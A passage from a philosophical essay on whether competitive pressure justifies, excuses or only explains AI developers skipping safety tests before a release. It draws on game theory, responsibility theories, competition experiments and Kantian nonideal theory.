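In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) object to such mutual excuses. Their paper is about how people should treat AI systems that may have interests of their own, not about releasing models early. Its main example is an invented company, OpenMind, that emulates a human brain in 2080. To make the emulation, Emma, safe and obedient, the company repeatedly erases her memories, deceives her and makes her suffer. OpenMind might say that if it treated Emma well, less ethical companies would overtake it and emulations would be worse off.

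Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning has a "perversely self-fulfilling character". If every company acts on it, they create the competition that each one fears, whereas they would have less reason to race if they all ignored it. This reply depends on how the companies affect one another, not on who gets hurt, so it applies equally well when the potential victims are members of the public.

It also casts doubt on the common argument that the rival's past haste proves it will always race. If the rival hurried because the developer did, its record is weak evidence of what it would do if the developer slowed down.

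Still, a company decides only for itself. It can agree that everyone would do better if all companies ignored the rationale, and reply that the others will race either way. Bradley and Saad concede that their objection may not be decisive and call the ethics of technological races "vexed". They add that the company in front has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. This is plausible for a leader with a long head start, which can slow down somewhat and still be ahead, but less so for one whose nearest rival is two weeks behind and would keep racing.

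### Two races with different payoffs

Whether the self-fulfilling objection succeeds depends on what each company would do if it could count on the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, gives a way to compare the possibilities. Each company either paces, by finishing its tests, or races, by cutting them. The first number in each cell below is how good the result is for the developer, and the second is the same for the rival.

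The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both confess.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival paces, the developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better by 1 in either case, so the developer's estimate of what the rival will do makes no difference. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paced.

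The second game is called an assurance game.

| Assurance game | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The developer now does best if both companies pace, but pacing alone is still its worst result. Let p be the chance that the rival paces. The developer's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Pacing is better when p is greater than one half. At p = 0.4 the developer expects 2.2 from pacing and 2.4 from racing, so it races. At p = 0.6 it expects 2.8 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it paces.

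Bradley and Saad's objection is strongest in the assurance game. If both companies put p at 0.4, both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right to be pessimistic. With the same payoffs and more trust, both would have paced and been better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, more trust would not change the outcome, because each company would race even if it were certain its rival would pace.

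If a developer in a prisoner's dilemma says "we would have stopped if they had," it is therefore either confused or insincere. It might still be acting defensively this time, since its rival is racing and pacing would lower its own payoff from 2 to 1. But it would also have raced against a rival that paced, to get 4 instead of 3, and that would have been an attempt to get ahead. It at least needs some other evidence that fear was its motive this time.

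The payoffs also depend on what the companies care about. Suppose the developer in the prisoner's dilemma counted the danger its racing imposes on the public as a loss of 1.5. Racing would then be worth 2.5 if the rival paced and 0.5 if it raced, while pacing would still be worth 3 and 1. The developer would do better to pace whatever its rival did. So a company that says it is trapped in a prisoner's dilemma is partly telling us how little weight it gives to other people's safety. Its payoffs explain why it races, but they don't excuse it unless the loss from pacing while its rival raced was more than we could ask it to bear.

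In the assurance game, a developer's excuse depends largely on whether its pessimism was reasonable. A chief executive who put p at 0.4 has some defence if the rival had already broken two promises to slow down, but not much if the executive never asked the rival about its plans and ignored public evidence that it was testing carefully.

Assurance becomes harder to get as more companies join. Suppose the developer has four rivals, and a single racer spoils the result for everyone who paces. If each rival has a 90% chance of pacing, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66%, so the developer should pace. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all four pace falls to about 41%, and the developer does better by racing, even though each rival will probably pace.

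### The duty to seek an agreement

Even if no company can fix the problems of the race alone, each might be to blame for not trying to fix them with the others. Held (1970) argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* that strangers can share responsibility for failing to organise themselves. In one of her examples, passers-by could free a man trapped in a collapsed building if they agreed on a method. If they argue until he dies, she thinks we may hold them responsible for not having formed a group that could decide. AI companies are in a much better position to organise than people who met a minute ago, because they know who the others are, employ lawyers and have months to talk.

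Collins (2013) argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* that when only an organised group could do what morality requires, and no such group exists yet, individuals can have a duty to take steps towards forming one. The organised group would then have the duty to act. Giving the first duty to each member avoids the problem of blaming a collection of companies that isn't an agent and can't decide anything. The developer can't make the rival agree to eight weeks of testing, but it can propose the agreement, answer the rival's proposals and offer proof of its own conduct. This partly fills the responsibility void, because even if neither company is to blame for racing, each may be to blame for never having tried to end the race.

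What the duty requires depends on the game. In an assurance game, companies mainly need reliable information. The developer could let outside evaluators confirm that it is finishing its tests. If the rival then puts the probability that the developer will pace at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the rival has reason to pace as well. No one has to threaten a penalty, because neither company wants to race against a rival it trusts to pace. Once the developer has good evidence that the rival will pace, it has no excuse for racing.

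In a prisoner's dilemma, information alone won't stop companies from racing, since each would take advantage of the other's restraint. An agreement needs a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine worth 2 on any company that races. Pacing is then worth more than racing whether the rival paces (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0), so both companies pace. Companies in this position should ask for a rule that binds them too, as Heath would require before excusing them.

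A developer may not know which game it is in, because it can't see its rival's payoffs. It can learn something about them by offering to finish its tests and let the rival verify this, if the rival will do the same. A rival in an assurance game has good reason to accept. A rival that refuses may distrust the verification, or it may want to race whatever the developer does, and its reasons for refusing may show which. If the rival asks for better inspections, the developer should try to provide them. If the rival wants no inspections at all, the developer has more reason to seek a legal rule.

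If antitrust law forbids an agreement, a developer should be open about its own testing while it asks the government for permission. A developer that has done all this without success isn't to blame for the lack of an agreement, but it still has to decide whether to finish its own eight weeks of tests.

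## When pressure lowers blame and when it only explains

Suppose the developer in the eight-week case releases its model early, and its chief executive has neither a justification nor a full excuse. She may still deserve less blame than someone who skipped the same tests without facing a rival. But a fact can help explain the release without lowering her blame. For example, she might have released the model early partly because she loves being first, and nobody would blame her less for that.

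### A fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing

It seems unfair to blame people who had no real chance to do right. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, build a theory of responsibility on this thought. They hold that a person has a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing only if she meets two conditions:

- **Normative competence:** she can recognise reasons for and against what she is doing, and can act on them.
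- **Situational control:** nothing outside her takes away a fair chance to use that competence.

Someone experiencing severe psychosis may fail the first condition. The courier with a knife at his ribs meets the first but fails the second. Brink and Nelkin think natural forces can also take away a person's fair chance, and mention Aristotle's captain, so on their view a threat doesn't have to come from another person. A market could in principle take away that chance too.

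Competence means having an ability, whether or not one uses it. If people were responsible only when they used it well, nobody could be blamed for giving in to temptation. But the ability has to be substantial. Some philosophers argue that anyone who could resist an urge when threatened with death could also resist it at other times. Brink and Nelkin reply with the case of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it were on fire, but can't leave it for his daughter's wedding. They would at least partly excuse him for staying at home. So the chief executive's past decisions to postpone products for ordinary reasons, such as a fault in the billing system, are better evidence that she could have waited. It isn't enough to show that she would have waited if a regulator had threatened her with prison.

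A rival that cheats makes the competition unfair, but the executive may still have had a fair chance to avoid endangering the public, and only that chance matters for her blame. Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, doubts that the idea of fair opportunity adds anything to the specific conditions it covers. He seems to be right when it comes to judging a company, because we can ask what the executive was able to see and do, and how hard her situation was, without also asking whether it was fair in some further sense.

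### The same act under light and heavy pressure

Brink and Nelkin describe the blame someone deserves as the product of two independent variables, wrongdoing and responsibility. In symbols,

D = W × R,

where D is the deserved blame, W is how wrong the act was, and R is the agent's degree of responsibility, from 0 for none to 1 for full. A justification brings W down to zero and a full excuse brings R down to zero. Mitigation lowers R part of the way. A mere explanation changes neither.

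Suppose two engineers, Rosa and Ivan, each sign a statement that a model has passed all its tests, knowing that five weeks of tests are missing. Rosa would have lost a bonus worth a week's pay if she had refused. Ivan's manager told him he would be fired the same day if he refused. He would then have lost his work visa and had to take his children out of school and leave the country. If W is 10 for both, and R is 0.9 for Rosa and 0.4 for Ivan, Rosa deserves 9 units of blame and Ivan deserves 4.

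The 6 units taken off Ivan's blame don't pass to his manager, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. The manager is to blame for making the threat and for getting a false statement signed, and we have to assess those wrongs separately.

Someone can have a real mitigating factor and still deserve a great deal of blame. Suppose the chief executive ordered both statements and decided to release the model. Her act put far more people at risk, so let W be 60. Even if pressure from investors lowered her R to 0.5, she would deserve 30 units of blame, more than three times as much as Rosa.

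The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure either variable. But the formula helps prevent counting the same loss twice. The executive might argue that the release was less wrong because the company stood to lose so much, then argue that she was less responsible for the same reason. Brink and Nelkin admit it is hard to tell when a threatened loss justifies an act and when it only excuses it, partly because people may be allowed to give extra weight to those they love. If the executive has already given the company's survival extra weight when judging how wrong the release was, she can't count it in full again when judging her responsibility.

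Brink and Nelkin also consider whether competence and situational control work separately or sometimes interact. They probably interact. An engineer who has been awake for thirty hours may still think clearly enough to refuse an ordinary request, and a rested engineer may be able to stand up to a manager's threat. An exhausted engineer facing the same threat has a better claim to mitigation than either.

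### Effort, sacrifice and how easily someone would have changed course

In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) argues that how much blame someone deserves can depend on how difficult it would have been to act well. She distinguishes two kinds of difficulty, effort and sacrifice, which often occur together but don't have to. A man who is terrified of heights makes a great effort if he crosses a high bridge to fetch a doctor, though he gives up almost nothing. A woman who signs away half her savings to pay for a stranger's operation makes a large sacrifice with very little effort.

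The chief executive can delay a model with one email, which takes little effort, but facing angry investors or resisting them for weeks may take more. Her sacrifice is harder to assess because others bear much of the loss. If the company loses $300 million in sales, most of that loss falls on its shareholders. Her own shares may lose a lot of value, but if she still has $200 million afterwards, she hasn't given up anything she needs. Ivan's job is worth far less money, but he would have lost his home without it.

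If every kind of difficulty lowered blame, greed would be a partial excuse, because a greedy executive finds it harder to give up first place than a modest one does. Under the legal standard of reasonable firmness, unusual timidity doesn't count as an excuse, and we can treat unusual greed the same way. We should ask how hard waiting would have been for someone in the executive's situation who cared about other people's safety as much as they should.

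In *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2013) measure responsibility differently, by how much circumstances would have had to change for the agent to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and for her to act on it. The smaller the change, the more responsible she is. If the chief executive would have waited had her head of safety objected once more, she was highly responsive to reasons. Ivan might have refused to sign only if another employer had already offered him a job and a visa, which is a bigger change.

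This measure gives doubtful results for stubborn people. Suppose a second executive would have gone ahead unless armed police had closed the data centre. Stopping her required a very large change, so by this measure she seems less responsible than the first executive. But if she was indifferent to the danger, most of us would blame her more. Coates and Swenson can reply that they are measuring what an agent is able to do, and that the second executive was able to listen but didn't care to. That is plausible, but we then need some way to tell inability from indifference other than counting the changes that would have moved her. In a related objection, Nelkin argues that even a fine-grained measure of responsiveness leaves out how difficult it was to act well, so we have to consider difficulty separately.

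### Whether the act came from a bad will

In *The Power of Excuses* (2019), Paulina Sliwa argues that an excuse shows that a wrong act was compatible with a morally adequate intention. If a friend misses your wedding because her train broke down, the breakdown excuses her because she did intend to come. This explains why things as different as tiredness, ignorance and threats can all serve as excuses. Her view is close to Silver and Garofalo's suggestion that an excuse stops us from inferring that the wrongdoer cared too little about the victim.

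On this view, we should look at what else the chief executive did when she released the model. She might have told customers which tests were missing, limited the model to vetted users for the first month, and kept the testers working so that she could withdraw it if they found a problem. Those steps would suggest that she meant to protect people and thought she couldn't wait. If she hid the missing tests and moved the testers to the next model, the rival's release date would do little to improve our view of her intention.

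An executive may sincerely want AI to cure diseases while giving almost no thought to the people she endangers by releasing a model early. Her aims for the next decade are good, but the intention that matters here is the one behind this release, and it is inadequate if it takes no account of those people.

Brink and Nelkin's theory can lead to a different verdict from Sliwa's. Suppose an executive was glad of the rival's announcement because she never liked testing, but her lenders would have closed the company if she had waited. She had little situational control, so Brink and Nelkin could say she deserves less blame. On Sliwa's view, the pressure hardly reduces her blame, because her intention was bad anyway. Frankfurt's discussion of Jones, who would have given in to a threat but acted for his own reasons, supports Sliwa's view here. Pressure can reduce the executive's blame only if it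 moved her to act.

Whether ignorance lowers blame is more disputed. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's principle doesn't account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. For example, a manager who has worked only at companies that skip tests may sincerely think this is normal. She is able to recognise the danger but has never thought about it. If only her ability counts, she is as responsible as someone who knew better, which Husak would find hard to accept. His objection does little to excuse the chief executive, because her safety staff told her the model needed eight more weeks.

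### Wealth, advisers, time and a powerful role

People who run frontier developers usually have more money, better advice and more time to think than most people who plead pressure. On each of these theories, having these advantages tends to count against mitigation. Advisers make it easier to recognise the reasons for waiting, and three weeks are long enough to weigh them. Wealth makes the personal sacrifice smaller. For Sliwa, these advantages matter as evidence, because someone with lawyers, engineers and cash has many ways to carry out a good intention. If they tried none, we have reason to doubt they had that intention.

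Her advantages may be smaller than they look. If all her advisers own shares that will rise when the model comes out, three weeks of discussion may only make her more confident in a bad plan. The board may also be ready to replace her with someone who will release the model at once. These facts can lower her blame a little, particularly if she inherited the advisers and the board, but less if she chose the advisers and designed their pay.

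It also seems fair to expect more firmness from someone who has accepted a powerful role. A firefighter should not refuse to enter a smoke-filled house to rescue a child just because she is afraid, although a passer-by may refuse. She took the job knowing it involved fires, she has the training and equipment, and the neighbours stayed outside because they relied on her. Two of the judges in the Erdemović case likewise thought it fair to expect more firmness from soldiers than from civilians.

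Much of this applies to a chief executive. She knew when she took the job that rivals would release models and investors would complain, and she is paid partly to handle such pressure. Other people also depend on her to resist it, because an engineer can object to a release but may have no power to stop it. Her duty to shareholders may favor a release, but they can't give her permission to endanger other people, since they have no right to do that themselves.

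A role raises what we may expect of someone only under the pressures that come with that role. Neither a firefighter nor a chief executive agrees to let criminals threaten her family. If someone threatened to hurt the executive's children unless she released the model, we should judge her much as we would judge anyone else. A new executive who took over last week, when the release date was already set, also deserves more leniency than the one who set it.

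### How much competition changes conduct

The evidence that competition makes decent people behave badly is weaker than many people assume, and some of it concerns other features of markets.

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech gave people the same choice between money and a mouse's life that Falk and colleagues used in their experiment with groups of eight. In one part, 124 people each decided alone, and 46% took €10 rather than save a mouse. In another, a seller and a buyer could split €20 by agreeing on a price, but the mouse would then die. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to trade for €10 or less. In a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers at a time, 76% of the 54 sellers were willing to do so.

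The big increase came when two people bargained, before the sellers had any rivals. Adding rivals raised the figure by only 4 percentage points, which is too little to mean much with so few sellers. The traders also had repeated chances to trade, while people in the first group decided once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) reproduced the difference between markets and individual decisions, but by testing further groups they found that repetition caused it, not the market. People who face the same temptation repeatedly may give in even without a competitor.

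In *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They invited research teams to design experiments, received 95 designs, and randomly picked 45 to run online with 18,123 people. Across all the experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. A randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

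The effect also depended heavily on the design. Huber and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of true effects across designs was about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single result. With around 400 people in each experiment, that standard error is roughly 0.1, which puts the standard deviation at about 0.16. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, so we can't learn much about competition in general from a single experiment. But these were short tasks for small payments, and a race worth billions of dollars might have a much stronger effect.

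Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a game that looks more like the AI industry. They analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs, each playing a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received a £2 prize but risked losing all earnings from the race. That risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

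Players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. A separate test of the players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. In one version of the analysis, if a player had just played Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times higher when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

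The finding in the title is less secure. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their main predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was only just statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again.

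Every pair was competing, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. Players who chose Unsafe also risked their own winnings, whereas the developer in the eight-week case risks other people's safety. The researchers acknowledge both limits. Their results support the modest claim that people in a race tend to rush when their rival does.

Competition may also change how people judge wrongdoing by others. Rotterdam School of Management's *Why unethical practices go unpunished in competitive markets* (2016) describes an experiment by Niek Hoogervorst and Pieter Desmet, who asked volunteers about an imaginary insurance firm that deliberately sold clients too much insurance. Half the volunteers believed the firm's market was stable, and half believed it was highly competitive. The second group was more willing to condone the practice when it was profitable. The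 school's account reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so the effect might be small. Still, the result suggests that a chief executive shouldn't take her colleagues' approval as proof that a release is acceptable, because the same pressure may be affecting their judgment.

The evidence about what happens inside AI companies is mostly descriptive. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, all of which had published principles and set up ethics review bodies. He concludes that these bodies often lacked the authority to change important decisions, and that faster development left them less time. He doesn't think the companies openly rejected ethics.

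Frimpong worked alone from public documents and interviewed nobody. He chose companies that faced strong competition and had already been in public disputes over ethics, so he had no company under less pressure to compare them with. He says he wasn't trying to establish cause and effect. One of his main examples is Google's dismissal of the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT started the current race. Companies can also weaken their ethics teams for reasons other than competition, including dislike of criticism.

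Even if Frimpong is right about competition, it excuses some people more than others. A reviewer who had two days to read a safety report and no power to stop the release deserves less blame for what she missed, but the executives who set those conditions can't use the same excuse.

### When most people would have done the same

A leader might use such evidence to argue that almost anyone in her position would have given in, so it is unfair to blame her. Some philosophers have drawn similar conclusions from older experiments in which small changes in a situation had large effects on behaviour. In one, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who believed they were early, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late.

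Brink, in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, answers that these experiments show what people did, not what they were able to do. The students who hurried past could have stopped, and stopping would have taken them a few minutes. He makes the same point about Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In the original study, 62.5% went to the maximum, but only 20% did when the experimenter gave his instructions from outside the room. When volunteers chose the strength of the shocks themselves, 95% refused to go past the point at which the other person protested. Brink concludes that most people were able to refuse.

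The variations show that people could recognise cruelty and avoid it when the pressure was lower, but they don't fully establish how hard it was to refuse with the experimenter standing there. More than a third of the original volunteers did refuse, and anyone who refused could simply leave, which is better evidence of how hard refusing was. Brink treats other people's behaviour as evidence of what a particular person can do, though further facts about her can overturn that evidence.

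He is more lenient about soldiers in battle. They may have to decide in a split second, exhausted and surrounded by noise, whether the person running towards them is an enemy. He thinks such conditions can impair their judgment enough to excuse them fully or in part, although not for plainly criminal acts such as torturing prisoners. He doubts that the excuse extends to soldiers who do wrong away from the fighting. A chief executive with three weeks to decide is much more like the soldiers away from the fighting, even if she describes her market in military terms.

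The number of people who yield to a pressure is a poor measure of how much it lowers blame. Suppose 97% of drivers on an empty road go slightly over the speed limit, and 97% of prisoners under torture give up a password. Any of the drivers could have slowed down and lost almost nothing. We know why they speed, but we have no reason to think it was hard not to. We excuse the prisoners because of the pain, and we would do so even if we didn't know how many others gave in.

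Pressure can also lower blame when few people yield to it. Suppose a hundred engineers are ordered to sign a false report, and ninety-five refuse because they can easily find other jobs. The five who sign would have lost their visas if they had refused. The high rate of refusal doesn't count against those five, because they had far more to lose by refusing than the others did.

High rates of yielding are some evidence that resisting is unfairly hard if the people who yielded cared about doing right, tried to resist and had a lot to lose. The race experiment provides little evidence of this kind. Its players had about £2 at stake and endangered nobody, so their choices can't show that it is unfairly hard for a company to resist a rival.

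A survey showing that nine out of ten of the chief executive's peers would also have released early wouldn't settle whether she is less to blame. She would have to show what she and the people who depend on her would have lost by waiting, why she couldn't reduce that loss in three weeks, and that someone who took the danger to the public seriously would still have found it very hard to wait. If waiting would only have meant a few months in second place, the survey would be a reason for regulators to expect more early releases, but not a reason to blame her less.

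## Acting rightly when others do not

If early releases are common in the industry, the chief executive could question the rule she broke instead of asking for leniency. She might argue that a duty to finish safety tests makes sense when every company finishes them, but can't bind a company in the same way when its rivals don't.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave this thought a framework in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In what he called ideal theory, we work out what a perfectly just society would be like, assuming that everyone will act justly and that history, nature and the economy allow it. Nonideal theory covers punishment, war, resistance to unjust regimes and other problems that arise because those assumptions are false. The chief executive is appealing to nonideal conditions by arguing that others don't do what they ought, so a rule meant for everyone to follow may not work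 as intended.

Rawls thought that justice still applies in such conditions. *The Right to Lie* (Korsgaard, 1986) explains that his stricter principles, such as equal liberty, then become goals to work towards. A very poor society may accept some inequality for a time if this helps create conditions in which equal liberty would be worth something to everyone. But the inequality must always benefit the people at the bottom, or it is oppression.

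By analogy, an early release would have to help create an industry in which companies finish their tests. It is more likely to do the opposite, because it gives the rival a reason to hurry next time.

Enoch points out in *Against Utopianism* that objections about feasibility start from what people will not do rather than what they cannot do. The chief executive can treat her rival's haste as a fact to plan around, since she doesn't control it. She can't treat her own company's unwillingness to test the same way, even though her rival has to plan around it.

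*Justice and Reciprocity* (Woodward 2016) criticises the division between ideal and nonideal theory. The division is hard to draw for safety rules, because people usually write them expecting some companies to cheat. As the Krupp judges argued about the laws of war, bad conditions are no reason to relax a rule written for those conditions.

### Korsgaard on the murderer at the door

The best-known case about whether moral rules change when we deal with wrongdoers comes from a 1797 essay by Immanuel Kant. In it, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside. Kant says you must not lie, even to save your friend. Korsgaard thinks his conclusion is wrong but comes from an attractive ideal, and she uses two of his own tests to show why.

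The first test, the Formula of Universal Law, requires us to act only on principles that everyone could act on. In Korsgaard's reading, a principle fails if the action would stop achieving its purpose once everybody did it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails, because if everyone did it, lenders would stop believing such promises. But lying to the murderer passes, because he assumes you don't know he is a murderer and so would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard says that by deceiving you he has "placed himself in a morally unprotected position".

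The second test, the Formula of Humanity, forbids treating people merely as means. Korsgaard takes this to require that the other person could agree to what we are doing, which means they must know what is going on and have some power over it. Lying to people or forcing them makes such agreement impossible, because it takes away their knowledge or their power. The test therefore rules out every lie, including the one to the murderer.

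Korsgaard concludes that the Formula of Universal Law applies in all conditions, while the Formula of Humanity is an ideal to live by in ordinary life. When living by the Formula of Humanity would make us tools of evil, it becomes a goal, and we may depart from it while still using it to choose the least objectionable course. She therefore allows exceptions to the ban on using people merely as means, even though that ban sounds absolute. Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that the universal-law test forbids lying too. If so, Korsgaard cannot rely on a difference between the two tests to permit it.

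Her test gives different results for different parts of the early release. The developer skipped three weeks of tests only to come first. That fails, because skipping tests would put nobody ahead if every company did it. Skipping tests to keep level with a rival may pass, because companies that all did so could stay level. Telling customers that testing is complete fails for the same reason as the false promise. If every developer said this whether or not it was true, customers would stop believing it.

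Kant also asked whether we could announce a principle without defeating our purpose. Korsgaard notes that you could announce that you lie to murderers and still deceive one, because he won't think you have recognised him. A developer could hardly announce that it will cut its tests whenever a rival gets close. Customers would trust it less, and a rival that wanted to provoke a faulty release would know how.

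Even if the other five weeks pass this test, that doesn't make the release permissible. As Korsgaard applies it, the test identifies people who rely on others not acting as they do. It is little help in judging harm to strangers. For that we need the Formula of Humanity, which the developer may set aside only to deal with evil. The people exposed to cyberattacks have done nothing evil, don't know about the missing tests, and have no power over the release.

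### When someone else's wrong changes your act

Tamar Schapiro, another philosopher in the Kantian tradition, has a different explanation of how rules can bend. In *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006), she argues that acts can be right or wrong "in themselves" and still become corrupted in nonideal circumstances. When I follow a rule, which act I perform depends partly on a practice I share with other people. If they have destroyed that practice, I may go through the same motions but perform a different act.

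In a 2003 essay she limited this to certain kinds of wrongdoing. She distinguished transgression, which breaks the rules of a practice but leaves it standing, from subversion, which undermines the practice itself. Suppose two neighbours take a boundary dispute to an arbitrator. If one lies about a measurement, there is still a hearing, and the other should go on telling the truth. If he has bribed the arbitrator, there is no real hearing, and the other neighbour only helps him cheat her if she honestly hands over her documents.

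It is hard to say which kind of wrongdoer the murderer is. Schapiro treats him as refusing to take part in the practice of honest conversation. But his plan works only if people normally tell the truth, so he looks more like a cheat who exploits the rules of that practice than someone who has destroyed them. In *The Constitutive Approach to Kantian Rigorism*, Cholbi (2013) objects that Schapiro's approach would justify many dubious exceptions. He would look instead at the details, or "fine print", of the agent's own principle, since changing them can change whether the act is wrong.

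A rival that skips its tests does wrong, but the developer's own tests still find faults in the developer's model, so they still serve a purpose. It would be different if the two companies had set up a joint testing laboratory and the rival had bribed the laboratory's staff to approve everything. Sending a model there would protect nobody and would make the laboratory seem more credible. The developer could rightly withdraw, but it would then have to test its model elsewhere, because the purpose of testing was to protect the public.

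### Murphy on doing one's fair share

Korsgaard and Schapiro ask when other people's wrongs permit us to do what we normally may not. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy argued that other people's failures don't require us to do more, at least where the duty is to help others. Suppose ten people could vaccinate a village if each gave $100, and five refuse. On Murphy's view, the other five still owe only $100 each, though they may give more.

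Critics reply with a case in which two children are drowning and one of the two adults nearby walks away. If the other adult has to do only her share, she may rescue one child and leave the second, which seems monstrous when she could easily save both. Murphy's principle is more plausible where the extra burden is large and lasts for years.

Under his principle, nobody could insist that the developer test for sixteen weeks to offset the rival's haste, or pay for damage that the rival's model does. But the developer's own share was eight weeks, and the rival's failure doesn't reduce that.

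The developer has a good reply, because Murphy measures morality's demands by how much we lose in meeting them. If every company tested properly, testing might cost the developer $8 million. Because the rival doesn't, the same tests also cost the developer $40 million in lost sales. The rival's failure has raised the cost of the developer's share sixfold, to $48 million, and a limit on sacrifice seems to rule that out.

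But Murphy was writing about the duty to help others, which is different from the duty not to endanger them. A haulier whose competitors overload their lorries will lose contracts if she keeps to the weight limit. She has a complaint against those competitors, and perhaps against the police, but it doesn't follow that she may drive an overloaded lorry past a school.

### Whom the permission is good against

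When someone's wrongdoing gives you a permission, it is primarily a permission to treat that person differently. The murderer loses his claim to be told the truth because of what he did himself, but your neighbours still have that claim, and you couldn't defend lying to them by pointing out that there is a murderer in the street.

Suppose the rival had promised the developer that both would finish their tests, then broke its word. The rival can't complain if the developer stops sharing research with it, keeps its own release date secret or recruits the rival's unhappy safety staff. By breaking the agreement, the rival also released the developer from its obligation to the rival not to race. But the developer still has a duty not to endanger the public, who never agreed to waive that duty.

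Even a step aimed only at the rival can affect other people. If the developer announces a false release date to mislead the rival, it also misleads customers who plan around that date. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, says that Kant had a similar worry. He held that a lie to the murderer wrongs humanity in general, because it damages the trust on which a system of rights depends. She therefore sees Korsgaard's account as a revision of Kant's view.

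Nisenbaum defends another answer, which the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte gave in 1798. Fichte wrote that you should tell the murderer that you owe him no answer, urge him to give up his plan and warn him that you will defend his victim. He suspected that people who see no choice but to lie are afraid for their own lives. Korsgaard agrees that plain speaking would be best if it worked, but thinks it obviously wouldn't work on a murderer.

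It is more likely to work with a company, which has customers, regulators and a reputation. The developer could publish its own test results, say publicly that the rival has published none and ask regulators to investigate. Fichte's suspicion is also worth applying to a chief executive who sees only two options, cutting her tests or losing. She may have overlooked a third because it protects the public but not her company's position.

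### What remains after a permissible act

Suppose the release was permissible because waiting would have been worse for the public. The developer may still have a moral remainder, which is what an agent owes after a permissible or excused act that harmed or wronged someone.

In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a leader who has captured a rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city. The leader believes that torture is always wrong, but orders the rebel tortured to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral crime. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle recognized this possibility.

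Bernard Williams described something milder, which he called agent-regret, in *Moral Luck* (1976). A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone would regret the death, but the driver feels agent-regret because he was the one who did it. His friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on untroubled.

The chief executive knew what she was risking when she decided, as the leader did, but like the driver she didn't intend anyone to suffer. Korsgaard's theory explains why regret would make sense even after the right decision. We regret departing from an ideal because we identify with it, and we can't identify with an ideal if we stop caring about it as soon as circumstances get in its way.

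Tessman warns in *Idealizing Morality* that a theory which tells us only what to do in bad conditions can hide unavoidable wrongdoing. A review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* describes an example. Lepora, a humanitarian doctor, was finishing a medical information session in a war-torn country when a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. That may have been the least bad answer, since it could protect his victims from disease. But an account that records only that she answered correctly leaves out most of what was wrong, as well as anything anyone could still have done to stop him.

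A developer with a permissible or excused early release may still owe three things:

1. It should be candid about the compromise, by telling customers and regulators which tests it skipped, why it skipped them and when it will finish them.
2. It should repair the harm, by completing the tests, withdrawing the model if they go badly and compensating people who suffer attacks that those tests would have prevented.
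3. It should work to end the conditions that forced the compromise. This includes the lobbying that Heath requires, and also changes that the company can make alone, such as a cash reserve large enough to survive the next delay.

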